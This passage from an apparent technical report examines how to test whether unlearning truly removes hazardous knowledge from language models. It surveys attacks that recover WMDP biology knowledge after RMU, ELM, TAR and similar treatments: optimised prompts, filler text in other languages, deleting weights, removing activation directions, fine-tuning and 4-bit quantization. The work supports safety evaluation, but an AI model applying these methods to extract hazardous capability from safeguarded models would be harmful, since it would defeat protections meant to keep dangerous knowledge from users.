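If unlearning lowers success per step from 90% to 70%, the success rate on a task that requires ten correct steps falls by 92%, and 20 attempts will more often than not all fail. The developer might conclude that the capability is gone, although the model still gets most steps right.

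A real user may be able to avoid the floor. If they can recognise a failed step and try each step up to three times, their success rate per step rises from 70% to 97%, and their success rate on the whole task rises from 2.8% to 76%. The test result of 2.8% would badly understate what they could do with the model.

### Finer measures and their weaknesses

Testers can often avoid a floor effect by measuring partial success. In the ten-step example, they could score each step separately, giving the model the correct result of the previous step. Twenty attempts would then give 200 results, enough to measure a success rate of 70% to within about six percentage points.

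Many steps in a dangerous procedure are ordinary laboratory work, so a model without any hazardous knowledge may also do well on them, and the tester needs a blank for each step. When steps are tested separately, a model may also complete every one if it is given the previous result, but lose track of the whole task when it works alone. Step scores are therefore more useful for showing that some capability remains than for predicting whether the model can complete the task.

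Partial credit can easily go to written answers that get the key fact wrong. If the correct answer is "the author was born in Rome", the answer "the author was born in Paris" shares all but one of its words. This helps explain why ROUGE, which scores word overlap, separated models with and without the knowledge so poorly in Dorna and colleagues' comparison. Partial credit raises the score of the blank (a model without the knowledge), so a model needs more knowledge before its score can be distinguished from the blank's.

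The most obvious finer measure for a question test is the probability of the correct answer, since it can rise long before the model's choice changes. But many unlearning methods lower this probability directly, and a model can give an answer a low probability while still having the information. Dorna and colleagues found that this probability correctly ranked models with and without the knowledge 82% of the time. Extraction strength, which measures how little of the correct text a tester has to supply before the model completes the rest, did so 92% of the time. It also changed less when they stored the weights less precisely, at 4 bits each, which is a common way to save memory. Its stability score was 0.95 out of 1, compared with 0.60 for probability.

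Shilov and colleagues trained a small correction for each token before measuring the loss, to offset artificially low probabilities. If a model has only learned to avoid Spanish words, this correction should remove much of its apparent ignorance. They also checked the loss on individual tokens, because a few extremely improbable words can raise the average even when the model predicts the rest well.

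Other measures may detect the effects of the unlearning method instead of remaining knowledge. *REMIND* (Cohen, Nemcovesky and Mendelson, 2025) replaces some of the words in a text with similar ones and records how much the loss changes. The loss changed less around unlearned texts than around texts the model was meant to keep or held-out texts. Cohen and colleagues interpret the difference as a trace of remaining memory, but the unlearning method could also have made the model insensitive to those texts without leaving anything an attacker could use. The measure also needs a classifier trained on up to 1,000 labelled examples, which a tester may not have for a new model. A calibration series with known amounts of knowledge could help decide between the two interpretations, because a measure of knowledge should rise with the amount present.

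### Broken models

A score can also be low because unlearning has damaged the model's general ability to answer. Similarly, substances in a biological sample can block the reaction a test relies on, so that a positive sample appears negative. Lombard and colleagues checked for this by testing each sample at two concentrations. Their reference gene is a second check, because a blocked reaction would lower its signal too.

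Some broken models are easy to spot. The one that Che and colleagues treated with gradient ascent could barely hold a conversation. Partial damage is harder to notice. In Krishnan and colleagues' experiment, unlearning also lowered scores on questions about people it had not targeted by about 25%, while the same models' ability to continue those people's biographies fell by only 10%. The models had lost some skill at answering questions, which probably also caused part of the drop on the targeted people.

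Common ways of ranking unlearning methods can reward damage to the model. On Dorna and colleagues' scale for forgetting, where higher means less knowledge, a model that had never seen the material scored 0.31. A model treated with gradient ascent plus a retain term scored 0.97, far more than ignorance alone would produce. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* describes a similar gap in tests of the measures. These tests penalise a measure if its score rises after further changes to the model, but not if it falls because text generation has been damaged. Dorna and colleagues excluded models that had lost more than 20% of their general usefulness before testing how stable the measures were. This removes the worst cases, but a loss of 15% can still hide a small amount of remaining knowledge.

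Testers could use harmless questions as a control, much as biologists use a reference gene, if the questions have the same format as the hazardous ones. Suppose a model knows the answers to 20% of the hazardous four-choice questions and 80% of the harmless ones, and unlearning makes it guess on half of all questions. Its hazardous score falls from 40% to 32.5%, which, after correction for guessing, suggests that it knows 10% of the answers. Its harmless score falls from 85% to 55%, which shows that it can use only half of what it knows. Dividing 10% by one half gives the true figure of 20%.

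This correction assumes that the damage affects both topics equally. Methods such as RMU are designed to disrupt hazardous topics more than others, so the harmless questions will understate the damage and the corrected figure will still be too low. Shilov and colleagues instead compared their treated model with earlier checkpoints of filtered models that predicted harmless text equally well. If the treated model is worse on the removed topic than an equally weak model that was never trained on it, general weakness can't explain the difference, though suppression still could.

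## Elicitation and the effort behind a test

A test score shows what a model did under one set of conditions. If a better prompt raises the score from 26% to 34%, the model was already capable of 34%, and another prompt might raise it further. Che and colleagues therefore treat the worst behaviour found in a test as a lower bound on the worst the model can do. Testers can't find the model's worst behaviour by trying every prompt, because there are far more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe.

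A high score is a valid lower bound on the model's capability only if the model did not reach it by luck and the tester did not supply the answers during the test. Some published tests fail one or both conditions. Calculations below without a cited source are this report's own.

### Kinds of elicitation

A tester making the least effort asks each question once, in plain words. The tester can also reword the questions or put worked examples (other questions with their answers) in the prompt. An automatic search can optimise the prompt by changing the text many times and keeping whatever raises the score. A tester with access to the model's insides can alter its internal activity as it runs, delete some of its weights, or train it further. Further training may teach the model what it was supposed to have lost, which makes the result harder to interpret.

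*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* reports several of these attacks on the same model, Zephyr-7B after RMU. The original model scored 64.4% on WMDP biology. The guessing formula puts the share of questions it answered without guessing at 52.5%.

| Test of the RMU model | Score | Share of the original knowledge brought out | Detection limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | 29.9% | 12% | 44% |
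| Optimised prompt | 53.9% | 73% | 7.5% |
| Deleting 0.9% of the weights | 54.0% | 74% | 7.5% |
| Removing one direction per layer from the internal activity | 64.7% | All of it | 5.5% |

The last column shows why a detection limit must state the effort behind it. The earlier figure of 5.5% for 1,273 questions assumed that a model uses everything it knows. If a test brings out only a share $e$ of the knowledge that remains, the expected score is

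$$S = g + (1-g)\,e\,r,$$

and the smallest detectable share known rises to $5.5\%/e$. With plain questions, a model treated with RMU could know 44% of the answers and still pass as a blank one time in twenty. The calculation assumes that RMU removed nothing, that the attacks added nothing, that a blank scores 25% and that a smaller remainder would come out at the same rate.

A tester cannot measure $e$ on the model under test, because nobody knows how much knowledge remains in it. The tester has to measure $e$ on a positive control instead, such as Deeb and Roger's model with hidden birthdays, where the plain test detected about 14% of the knowledge.

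Effort includes access and skill as well as computing time. The attack that reached 64.7% required the original model, which the attackers compared with the treated one to find the directions to remove. Without the original, the same kind of attack reached only 52.5% to 54.6%. Li and colleagues had reported that GCG, a standard prompt search, failed against RMU, but a version of GCG adapted to the way RMU works reached 53.9%. Reporting only that GCG was tried is therefore too vague a description of effort.

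Simple changes to the wording of a prompt can also draw out knowledge that was supposed to have been removed. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) reports tests of a Llama-3-8B model treated with ELM, a method that trains a model to respond as if it lacked the knowledge. The model scored 32.5% on the plain questions and 32.9% when they were rewritten as poems, so a tester who stopped there would have reported that the model was robust. Adding English filler text raised the score to 38.7%, and Hindi filler text raised it to 54.7%.

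Large relative gains need more careful interpretation. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reports that translating questions into languages such as Farsi raised one unlearned model's accuracy by more than 1,100%. A gain that large is possible only if the original accuracy was below 9%, far less than guessing would give. The model must often have failed to give a usable answer to the original questions, so part of the gain probably came from getting it to answer at all.

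### Eleven attacks on 65 models

Che and colleagues made the broadest comparison of elicitation methods for unlearned models. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight checkpoints from each method as unlearning progressed. They also included one published model, for a total of 65.

Che and colleagues then used five attacks on the prompt and six on the model. The prompt attacks were a hand-written opening and four kinds of automatic search. Of the attacks on the model, two disturbed its internal activity, one deleted 15% of its weights, and three trained it further on biology papers or Wikipedia text. Each attack had to find a single change that worked for all questions, which makes it harder to force the right answer to any particular one. For the attacks that did not involve training, they used 64 biology questions they had set aside.

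The table gives the best checkpoint for each method. The conversation score, out of 1, was measured before the attacks.

| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack on the model itself | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.71 |
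| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.71 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.78 |

TAR, which trains a model to withstand simulated fine-tuning attacks, did best of all the methods, but its score still reached 36% under the strongest attack. Its conversation score was only 0.12, and Che and colleagues found that it often struggled to write fluently, so its 36% is poor evidence that the capability was removed.

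Representation rerouting shows how much the verdict can depend on the effort behind a test. By the guessing formula, the estimated share of questions the model can answer without guessing is 1% before attack, 4% after the best prompt attack and 55% after the best attack on the model itself. The rise in raw score from 26% to 28% under the best prompt attack may be luck. If five attacks only made the model guess again, the best of the five scores would still be about 1.4 points above the average.

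The stronger attacks also took less computation. One prompt search passed text through the model between 5,120 and 25,600 times, while the attacks on internal activity needed 600 forward and 600 backward passes. Che and colleagues describe the fine-tuning attacks as taking at most 16 training steps on at most 128 examples, but their list of settings includes runs of 25 and 50 steps on 400 examples. The list is the better source for citing the level of effort behind these results.

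Attacking a model's weights can also help a company that never releases them. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of further training on biology papers did at least as well as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed a prompt attack that the rest of the team could not see, and further training matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. A developer can therefore attack the weights to get a cautious estimate of what unknown prompts could achieve, though the five exceptions show that an unknown prompt can sometimes do better.

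The Hindi filler result of 54.7% fits this pattern. It is well above the 38% that Che and colleagues' best prompt attack reached against ELM, and well below the 71% they reached by changing the model. The comparison is rough because the two ELM models scored differently before the attacks (32.5% and 24%). Che and colleagues also tried translation and prompts with many worked examples, found that neither worked, and left them out of the main comparison.

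All 65 models came from one original model, so other models may behave differently. How much an attack raised a model's WMDP score also did not strongly predict how the model would do on the Institute's own evaluation of biological abilities.

### Several failures may count as one

If a developer reports that five different attacks failed, this may amount to fewer than five independent pieces of evidence, because the attacks may overlap. Che and colleagues measured the overlap among 11 attacks. They made a table of how much each attack raised each model's score, giving more weight to models with more successful unlearning. They analyzed it with principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying patterns that can reproduce most of the variation in a table. Three patterns accounted for 89% of the variation. If the attacks had been unrelated and equally variable, three patterns would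 have accounted for about 27%.

This figure reflects the strong attacks more than the weak ones because Che and colleagues did not rescale the columns. Fine-tuning raised some scores by 40 points, so it contributed much more variation than prompts that raised them by two. For the prompt attacks, a better guide is the correlation between their results across models, which ranged from 0.78 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match.

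The design effect, used earlier for groups of similar questions, gives a rough estimate of how many independent attacks a set of correlated ones is equivalent to. Five attacks with a correlation of 0.78 count as about 1.2 independent ones, and five with a correlation of 0.97 count as about 1.02. Suppose each attack has a 50% chance of missing hidden knowledge. Five independent attacks would all miss it only 3% of the time, but five that always succeed or fail together would all miss it 50% of the time.

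The true overlap may be smaller for a fully treated model. The 65 models include early checkpoints that had lost little of their score, so no attack had much to recover, and that alone makes all the attacks look alike. Correlations between prompt attacks and attacks on the model itself were generally weaker, so after one failed prompt search, a tester with a limited budget is likely to get more additional evidence from an attack on the weights than from another prompt search.

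### Can a prompt supply the answers?

Feng and colleagues object that an optimised prompt may put knowledge into the model instead of bringing it out. Their example is the prompt that raised the RMU model to 53.9%. It had about 100 tokens, each chosen from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so it could hold 100 × log₂ 32,000, or about 1,500 bits. They estimate that storing the answers to 55% of about 1,300 questions, at 2 bits each, takes 1,430 bits. By this count, the prompt could have contained every answer the attack recovered.

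The count is generous to the prompt's defenders, if anything. Someone who only wants to raise a guesser's score to 55% does not need to spell out any answers in full. Information theory gives the minimum as

$$2 - H(0.55) - 0.45\log_2 3 \approx 0.29 \text{ bits per question},$$

where $H(0.55)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with a 55% chance. That makes about 380 bits for 1,300 questions, a quarter of what the prompt could hold.

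The prompt had room for hundreds of separate answers, but it very probably did not contain them. The attackers fitted it to six questions, whose correct letters amount to 12 bits. They also guided the search with the original model's internal activity on those questions. That activity contains far more than 12 bits of information, but nearly all of it concerns the same six questions. No search can extract the answer to an unrelated question from data that contains no information about it.

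The prompt could more easily have carried a general trick. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on this test. A prompt that only made the model favour long options could lift its score from 29.9% to 46% without drawing out any knowledge of biology, and six questions might be enough to find such a prompt. Feng and colleagues are right to be suspicious of the result, but mainly because of this possibility rather than the number of bits in the prompt.

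For their second piece of evidence, they trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on the WMDP biology questions until it had overfitted, meaning that it had memorised the test. They fitted a prompt to this copy using seven questions, then gave the same prompt to the original model, which had never had that training. The original model's score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, or about 177 more correct answers.

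In this case, the search could at least have found the answers to the other questions, because the overfitted copy had memorised them. A simpler possible explanation is that a good prompt just helped this model with the format, since small models often contain knowledge that doesn't show when they must answer by choosing a letter. Che and colleagues' best prompt attack also raised their untreated model's score, from 70% to 75%.

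Feng and colleagues report no control that would separate the two explanations. They could have fitted a second prompt to a copy that had memorised scrambled answers. If that prompt had helped as much, the gain could not have come from the answers. They could also have tried the first prompt on an exam in another subject, where better formatting should help but biology answers should not. Without such controls, the experiment supports only the conclusion that a prompt can raise the score of an untreated model. A rise after unlearning therefore does not prove that the treatment had hidden something.

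The gain may also be limited to one answer format. The prompt that gave the RMU model a score of 53.9% when it chose a letter gave it only 26.3% when it wrote its answer, which was little improvement. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* similarly reports that, with such prompts, the model became able to discuss the questions, but its written answers were often wrong and overconfident. A tester who cares about what a user could learn from the model should require a gain in written answers too.

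Feng and colleagues propose that testers disclose an "injection budget", a limit on how much information an attack may put into the model. This is a good idea, but the size of the change to the model is a poor measure of that information. Removing one direction from each layer involves thousands of numbers per layer, far more than 1,500 bits, and changing the weights involves even more. By that standard, every attack on the model itself would be suspect. The budget should instead measure how much the attacker's data could reveal about the answers being tested.

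### An attack needs its own blank

*REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt search that shows how such a budget can run out. The search attacked six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 100 WMDP biology questions. For each question, a second language model wrote up to 4,220 new wordings. This second model had the correct answer and, after each round, received the probabilities that the target model had assigned to the four options. Rybak and colleagues counted a question as recovered if any wording made the correct option the most probable.

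Scores were between 21% and 32% before the attack and ranged afterwards from 31%, for a model trained with a form of gradient ascent, to 93%, for one trained to say "I don't know". Rybak and colleagues conclude that unlearning had left the knowledge in place.

A model with no knowledge could produce a similar result, because ten independent random guesses among four options include the right one 94% of the time, and thousands almost always do. The blank for this attack could therefore be close to 100%, so comparing 93% with the usual 25% would be a serious mistake.

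The tries were not independent guesses, or every model would have scored near 100%. A model that picks the same letter whatever the wording gains nothing from more tries, so its blank stays near 25%, while a model whose choice changes easily will eventually pick the right option. The spread from 31% to 93% may therefore reflect how sensitive each model is to wording, whether or not it has any hidden knowledge of biology. Two of the models scored almost the same before the attack (25% and 22%) but reached 60% and 33% after it. Rybak and colleagues attribute this to a difference in how well the knowledge was hidden, but sensitivity to wording would explain it equally well.

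The attack could also easily have supplied the answers. Choosing one of 4,220 wordings can convey up to 12 bits about a question, and specifying the answer takes only 2. Unlike the prompt fitted to six questions, this search used the correct answer to every question it was scored on. Some of the new wordings also changed the meaning. One original question asked whether certain purification methods could be used on toxins with a laboratory robot. The successful rewording asked whether a robot could purify any known toxin "definitively and without exception", which may have a different answer.

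Rybak and colleagues also had models write answers to questions about TOFU's fictitious authors. Rewording the questions raised success rates from between 0% and 4.75% to between 8.25% and 60%. Written answers are much harder to guess, so these results are better evidence of hidden knowledge. They still need a blank, a model that never learned about these authors, because the new wording can give away the answer. In one published example, the question was where an author grew up and how this might have influenced her work. The correct answer named Karachi, but the reworded question that counted as a success already contained that word, so a model that had never heard of the author could have repeated it.

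The obvious control is to run the same search on a model that never had the knowledge, such as one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. Rybak and colleagues did not test such a model. An easier control would use the unlearned model itself. The tester randomly picks a wrong option for each question and runs the search to make the model choose it. If the search succeeds with wrong options about as often as with right ones, its success shows only that the model's answers are easy to steer. Only a higher success rate with right options could count as evidence of knowledge.

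### Recovery by rounding the weights

Quantization, which rounds a model's weights so that each takes fewer bits to store, can partly undo unlearning. People who run a model on their own hardware often use only 4 bits per weight, which allows at most 16 different values. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), models treated by unlearning methods that also protect general ability retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. Simple rounding uses no text, so it cannot have taught the models the answers.

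*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) gives the usual explanation. Unlearning changes each weight very little, and if the change is smaller than the gap between the values quantization allows, the new and original weights usually round to the same number. With 8 bits there are up to 256 values, so the gaps are much smaller than with 4 bits and more of the change survives. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) puts the typical change in an 8-billion-parameter model at about a millionth, which is about 800 times smaller than the gap in a common 4-bit format.

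This explanation is incomplete. A change of one 800th of a gap pushes only about one weight in 800 over a rounding boundary, but each of those weights moves by a whole gap. On average the change survives, spread over roughly 10 million of the 8 billion weights. In *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, Yuan and Yuan (2026) trace much of the recovery to the software used for unlearning. Two widely used programs store the weights in a 16-bit format during training and round them after every step. Most updates are too small to survive this rounding, so 83% to 95% of the weights never move. The surviving changes are concentrated in weights close to zero, where some 4-bit formats round them away.

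To test this, Yuan and Yuan changed only the rounding during training, so that a small update sometimes moved a weight to the next value instead of never moving it. The score for how much of a set of unlearned news articles the model could reproduce after 4-bit rounding fell from 30.2 to 0.09. Those models had been unlearned more heavily than necessary, but the new rounding still cut the recovery by 92% in models whose unlearning was stopped earlier.

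Rounding may matter less for dangerous knowledge than the 83% figure suggests. In Yuan and Yuan's heavily treated models, rounding brought back word-for-word recitation but did not raise the score on questions about the articles. *KUDA* (2026) reports an unlearning method whose WMDP results held up at both 4 and 8 bits, and *Forgetting That Sticks* found recovery of only 0.06 to 0.07 with a common 4-bit format. Recovery also depends on the format, since Yuan and Yuan saw strong recovery with one version of a popular 4-bit method and almost none with another. A developer who releases weights should therefore repeat the removal check in each format people are likely to use.

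## Relearning tests

Further training can bring out knowledge that prompts fail to reach, but it can also teach the model something new. A relearning test is therefore most convincing when the training material could not have taught the model the answers to the test questions. If the score then rises, the model must already have contained some of the answers. If the score does not rise, the knowledge may be gone, or the training may have been too short or of the wrong kind to bring it out. As before, calculations without a cited source are this report's own.

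Feng and colleagues recount an early experiment from *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, in which researchers trained an RMU-treated Zephyr-7B model on just five samples from the retain set. Its WMDP biology score rose from 29.9% to 62.4%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. That is about 414 more correct answers, far more than five unrelated texts could have taught. The model probably didn't gain them by learning to exploit the answer options either, since even Llama 3.3 70B got only 54.7% from the options alone. After correction for guessing, the model had regained about 95% of its original knowledge, so RMU had hidden nearly all of it rather than removed it.

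### Facts that can't teach one another

Retraining on harmless text is unlikely to teach a model hazardous facts, but it may also fail to undo an unlearning method aimed narrowly at the hazardous topic. Deeb and Roger designed a test that retrains the model on the targeted topic itself. The test needs facts that the model can recall and that unlearning is supposed to remove, chosen so that knowing some doesn't help in guessing the others. Two of their examples are that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 and that the arcade game Pac-Man came out in 1980.

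The tester applies the unlearning method to all of the facts, then retrains the model on some of them and tests it on the rest. Because the method treated every fact in the same way, retraining on one part may also undo whatever hides the other. If $T$ is the part used for retraining and $V$ is the part held back for testing, the quantity of interest is

$$\max_{\text{attack}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(V,T)}\left[\text{Accuracy}_V\big(\text{Attack}_T(U_{T\cup V}(\theta))\big)\right],$$

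where $U_{T\cup V}(\theta)$ stands for the weights after unlearning both parts. This is the accuracy on the held-back facts after the best attack that uses only the others, averaged over different ways of splitting them. A good unlearning method keeps it low. Deeb and Roger tried only one kind of attack, ordinary retraining, so their results are a lower bound on what a better attack could recover.

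They used four datasets.

| Dataset | Facts | Why one fact should not reveal another |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Events of the 20th century and when they happened | The events are separate |
| MMLU | Exam questions in ten broad categories | The retraining and test questions come from different categories |
| WMDP-Deduped | Biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP | A filter removed similar questions |
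| Random Birthdays | Made-up people and their years of birth | The years are random |

Some of WMDP's cybersecurity questions were near-copies of each other, and others tested a skill, such as working out which input makes a piece of code return a certain value. Deeb and Roger used keywords to remove the skill questions and an automatic measure of similarity to remove the near-copies. They set the similarity measure so strictly that only 785 of 3,260 questions remained, and most of the questions it removed were not near-copies.

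Each dataset had five groups of 157 questions. Deeb and Roger retrained the model on four groups (628 questions), tested it on the fifth, and averaged the results of two runs with different test groups. They mainly used Llama 3 8B and tested three unlearning methods: gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and training on wrong answers. In the main comparison, they only used settings that reduced the model's score by 5% or less on material it was meant to keep.

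For the three datasets of facts that the model had learned in its original training, retraining brought accuracy back close to its original level, with a recovery rate of at least 88% for every method. The Years dataset provides the clearest evidence, because a model cannot work out when Pac-Man came out from the year Juan Carlos became king.

### What a recovery rate of 88% means

Deeb and Roger define the recovery rate as

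$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model on } V \text{ after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model on } V \text{ after the same retraining}}.$$

Retraining the original model as well is a sensible precaution, since practice with the question format can raise both models' scores. But the recovery rate divides the treated model's raw accuracy by the original's, and both include lucky guesses. If the original model scores 64% and unlearning removed all of the knowledge, the treated model would still score about 25% by guessing, and its recovery rate would be 39%.

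Subtracting the blank's score $b$ from both accuracies corrects this:

$$R_b = \frac{A_{\text{unlearned}} - b}{A_{\text{original}} - b}.$$

If the original model scored 64%, a recovery rate of 88% means the unlearned model scored 56.3%. Subtracting a blank of 25% from both scores lowers the recovery rate to 80%. A blank of 40%, which is about what O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored on the full biology test, lowers it to 68%. Most of the knowledge came back in either case, so the main conclusion holds, but less was recovered than 88% suggests.

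The corrected rate of 80% is also less certain. Deeb and Roger calculate that the uncertainty in each accuracy is at most 5.5 percentage points, based on the 314 questions in two test groups. If the errors in the two accuracies were independent, the corrected rate could be off by about 18 points in either direction. The true margin is probably smaller because both models answered the same questions. The existence of hidden knowledge is better supported than any single rate, since three methods gave similar results on three datasets.

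A relearning test also has a detection limit. With 314 four-option questions and a blank of 25%, the limit is about 11% of the facts, assuming that retraining brings out everything that remains. In the experiment with deliberately hidden birthdays, retraining brought out only about 79% of the knowledge, which would raise the limit to 14%. A model could therefore have kept a tenth of the facts even if the test shows no recovery.

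The result for the planted birthdays was very different. Gradient ascent and training on wrong answers had recovery rates below 35%, though RMU's was still high. A rate of 35% may be no higher than the blank, in which case it isn't evidence that any of the knowledge survived. If the original model scored about 98% on the birthdays, as the model in the hiding experiment did at first, a recovery rate of 35% corresponds to an accuracy of 34%. The model that had never seen any birthdays reached an accuracy of 31.2% after the same retraining, equivalent to a recovery rate of 32%. The difference is well within the margin of error.

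The results for these two methods should therefore be reported as "nothing detected", although about a tenth of the birthdays could still be in the weights. These results also make the high recovery rates more credible, because retraining did not raise every model's score.

### Could the retraining have taught the answers?

Feng and colleagues object that relearning tests may add knowledge to a model, which testers then mistake for recovered knowledge. Their main evidence is the TOFU experiment described earlier, in which learning about some fictitious authors improved a model's answers about others.

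The same thing can happen with WMDP. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, trained models on 1,020 of the biology questions and tested them on 255 others. One was O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model, which had seen almost none of the material. Its score rose from 40.8% to 61.8%. An unlearned model that reached 62% after the same training would therefore not necessarily have retained the knowledge, since a model that had never learned most of it did just as well.

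Practice with the format is unlikely to explain a rise of 21 points. In O'Brien and colleagues' own check, extra multiple-choice practice raised a filtered model's score by only about two points. The hazardous questions themselves probably helped. Some may share facts with the test questions, and they may also have taught the model which kinds of answer tend to be correct in WMDP. The filter could also have missed some relevant documents, leaving the model with a little real knowledge that the training brought out.

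The best reply to the objection is to use both controls from the birthday experiment. The test facts must be independent of the retraining facts, and a model without the knowledge must go through the same retraining. The Years and WMDP-Deduped experiments had the first control but not the second, because there is no version of Llama 3 that never learned those facts. O'Brien and colleagues' models could provide the second control for biology. A tester could apply an unlearning method to the unfiltered model, retrain both it and a filtered model on the same questions, which must be independent of the test questions, and count only the difference between their scores as recovered knowledge.

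Feng and colleagues also found that the result depends on the format of the retraining material. They took one model that had unlearned WMDP biology from multiple-choice questions and another that had unlearned it from research papers, then retrained each on both formats. Recovery tended to take fewer examples when the retraining format matched the unlearning format. This is a reason to distrust negative results, because a tester who picks the wrong format may miss knowledge that is there, but it casts much less doubt on positive ones. Deeb and Roger used prose for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining, and the knowledge still came back.

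The result can also depend on how answers are scored. After retraining, Feng and colleagues' unlearned models chose the correct letter about as often as the original model. Their scores did not recover in the same way when based on the probability they gave to the text of each answer, especially after negative preference optimization. One explanation is that the models had learned to pick letters without regaining the facts. Another is that the unlearning method, which makes certain text less probable, was still suppressing correct answers even where the model had the relevant knowledge. A tester should report both scores, with a blank for each, because either score alone could be misleading.

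### Retraining models that never had the knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues ran a relearning test in which they trained their models on the WMDP biology forget set for about 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. Most earlier relearning tests had used fewer than 2,000 steps, and some fewer than 20. The forget set includes papers that the test questions were based on, so this training could teach the answers. A rise in score would therefore not by itself show that a model already had the knowledge before the training.

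The comparison between models is more informative. The filtered models serve as blanks for models that had the hazardous knowledge before undergoing circuit breaking (representation rerouting). Both kinds have the same design and received the same retraining, but the filtered models gained hazardous knowledge much more slowly. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by existing methods.

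Another experiment repeated the procedure with Wikipedia articles to test whether training without hazardous content would have the same effect. The filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not improve, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working. Wikipedia articles contain some biology, but if they had taught the models the answers, the filtered models should have improved too. The knowledge must therefore have been in the circuit-broken models already. This experiment is among the cleanest demonstrations of residual capability because the training material was harmless and the control models had never been taught the hazardous material.

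The filtered models' resistance is not a permanent barrier. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could run thousands more at little extra cost. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, or roughly 0.2% of the processor time needed to train one of the models. They think the main obstacle would be finding good training data, which could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help.

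An attacker may not need to retrain the model if the missing information can go into the prompt. In the open-book test described earlier, the filtered models could use an abstract that contained the answer, but the circuit-broken models often could not. O'Brien and colleagues then combined the two attacks by fine-tuning the models before giving them the abstracts. This defeated every defence they tested, including the combination of filtering and circuit breaking.

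This result is weak evidence of how dangerous the models would be. O'Brien and colleagues asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract in hand, so the test mostly measures reading comprehension. They also note that someone who can search for hazardous text can read it without a model's help. But the result suggests a check for relearning tests. As long as a treated model fails the open-book test, its score without the abstract can't be used to judge what it knows. A tester could keep retraining the model until its open-book score recovers, and only then test it without the abstract.

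### Slow recovery does not prove absence

Developers often support a claim of removal by reporting how many retraining steps a model withstood. This number depends heavily on the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. Rosati and colleagues retrained published models at five learning rates for up to 510 steps, stopping once a model scored above 60% on the held-out biology questions. For four of these rates, the table gives the average number of steps taken to pass 60%, or the average final score where the models did not pass it.

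| Model | Score before retraining | Rate 0.000001 | Rate 0.000005 | Rate 0.00001 | Rate 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no unlearning | 48% | 93 steps | 30 steps | 20 steps | 10 steps |
| ELM | 20% | 120 steps | 33 steps | 23 steps | 20 steps |
| RMU | 26% | Not reached (56%) | 40 steps | 30 steps | 23 steps |
| TAR | 29% | Not reached (31%) | 126 steps | 66 steps | 66 steps |
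| Strongly filtered model | 41% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reached (48%) | 126 steps |

A tester who tried only the lowest learning rate would have seen the TAR model's score barely move in 510 steps. At five times that rate, the score passed 60% after about 126 steps. Deeb and Roger also recovered accuracy after representation noising, which is designed to resist fine-tuning. They searched more widely than usual for a good learning rate and training length, and reached the same accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

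The starting scores also complicate the comparison, because a model that starts at 20% has further to climb than one that starts at 48%. Ideally, a tester would compare models that start at the same score. Here, starting scores cannot explain why the filtered model was slowest, since it started higher than any of the unlearned ones. But it is a weaker model than Llama and may learn more slowly for that reason. Small differences in the table mean little, because with 255 test questions a score near 60% has a margin of error of about six points, and a model can cross the line early or late by chance.

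The mathematics of training explains why speed is a poor measure of knowledge. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly moving the weights downhill. According to a standard worst-case result that Rosati and colleagues use, the number of steps $k$ needed to reach a nearly flat point grows as

$$k \ge \frac{\left(L\,\lVert \theta_0 - \theta_* \rVert\right)^2}{\epsilon^2}.$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the starting point, $\theta_*$ is the destination, $\epsilon$ is how flat the end point must be, and $L$ measures how sharply the slope can change along the way. A larger $L$ forces the trainer to take smaller steps. If a developer makes $L$ ten times as large, the bound becomes a hundred times as large, even if the model's knowledge is unchanged.

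Rosati and colleagues built a defence called SpecDef on this principle. It greatly enlarges some components of the weights in a few layers and adds new layers that cancel the effect, so the model's answers stay practically the same. They applied it to a Llama model that had not undergone unlearning. With a scaling factor of 10,000, every attempt at retraining broke the model, and its average score ended between 18% and 24%. The test recovered none of the model's hazardous knowledge, although all of it was present beforehand.

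Counting a broken model as a successful defence is reasonable when the aim is to stop an attacker who wants a working model, but in a removal check a broken model is a failed measurement. A tester should discard any run in which general ability collapses and try a different training method.

An attacker can also undo the protection. Rosati and colleagues proved that adding $k-1$ layers for each treated one reduces the scaling factor to its $k$-th root. In a test with one treated layer and a scaling factor of a billion, three added layers were enough for the model to pass 60% after 30 steps. They conclude that controlling the speed of training can make accidental misuse less likely but cannot stop a capable attacker.

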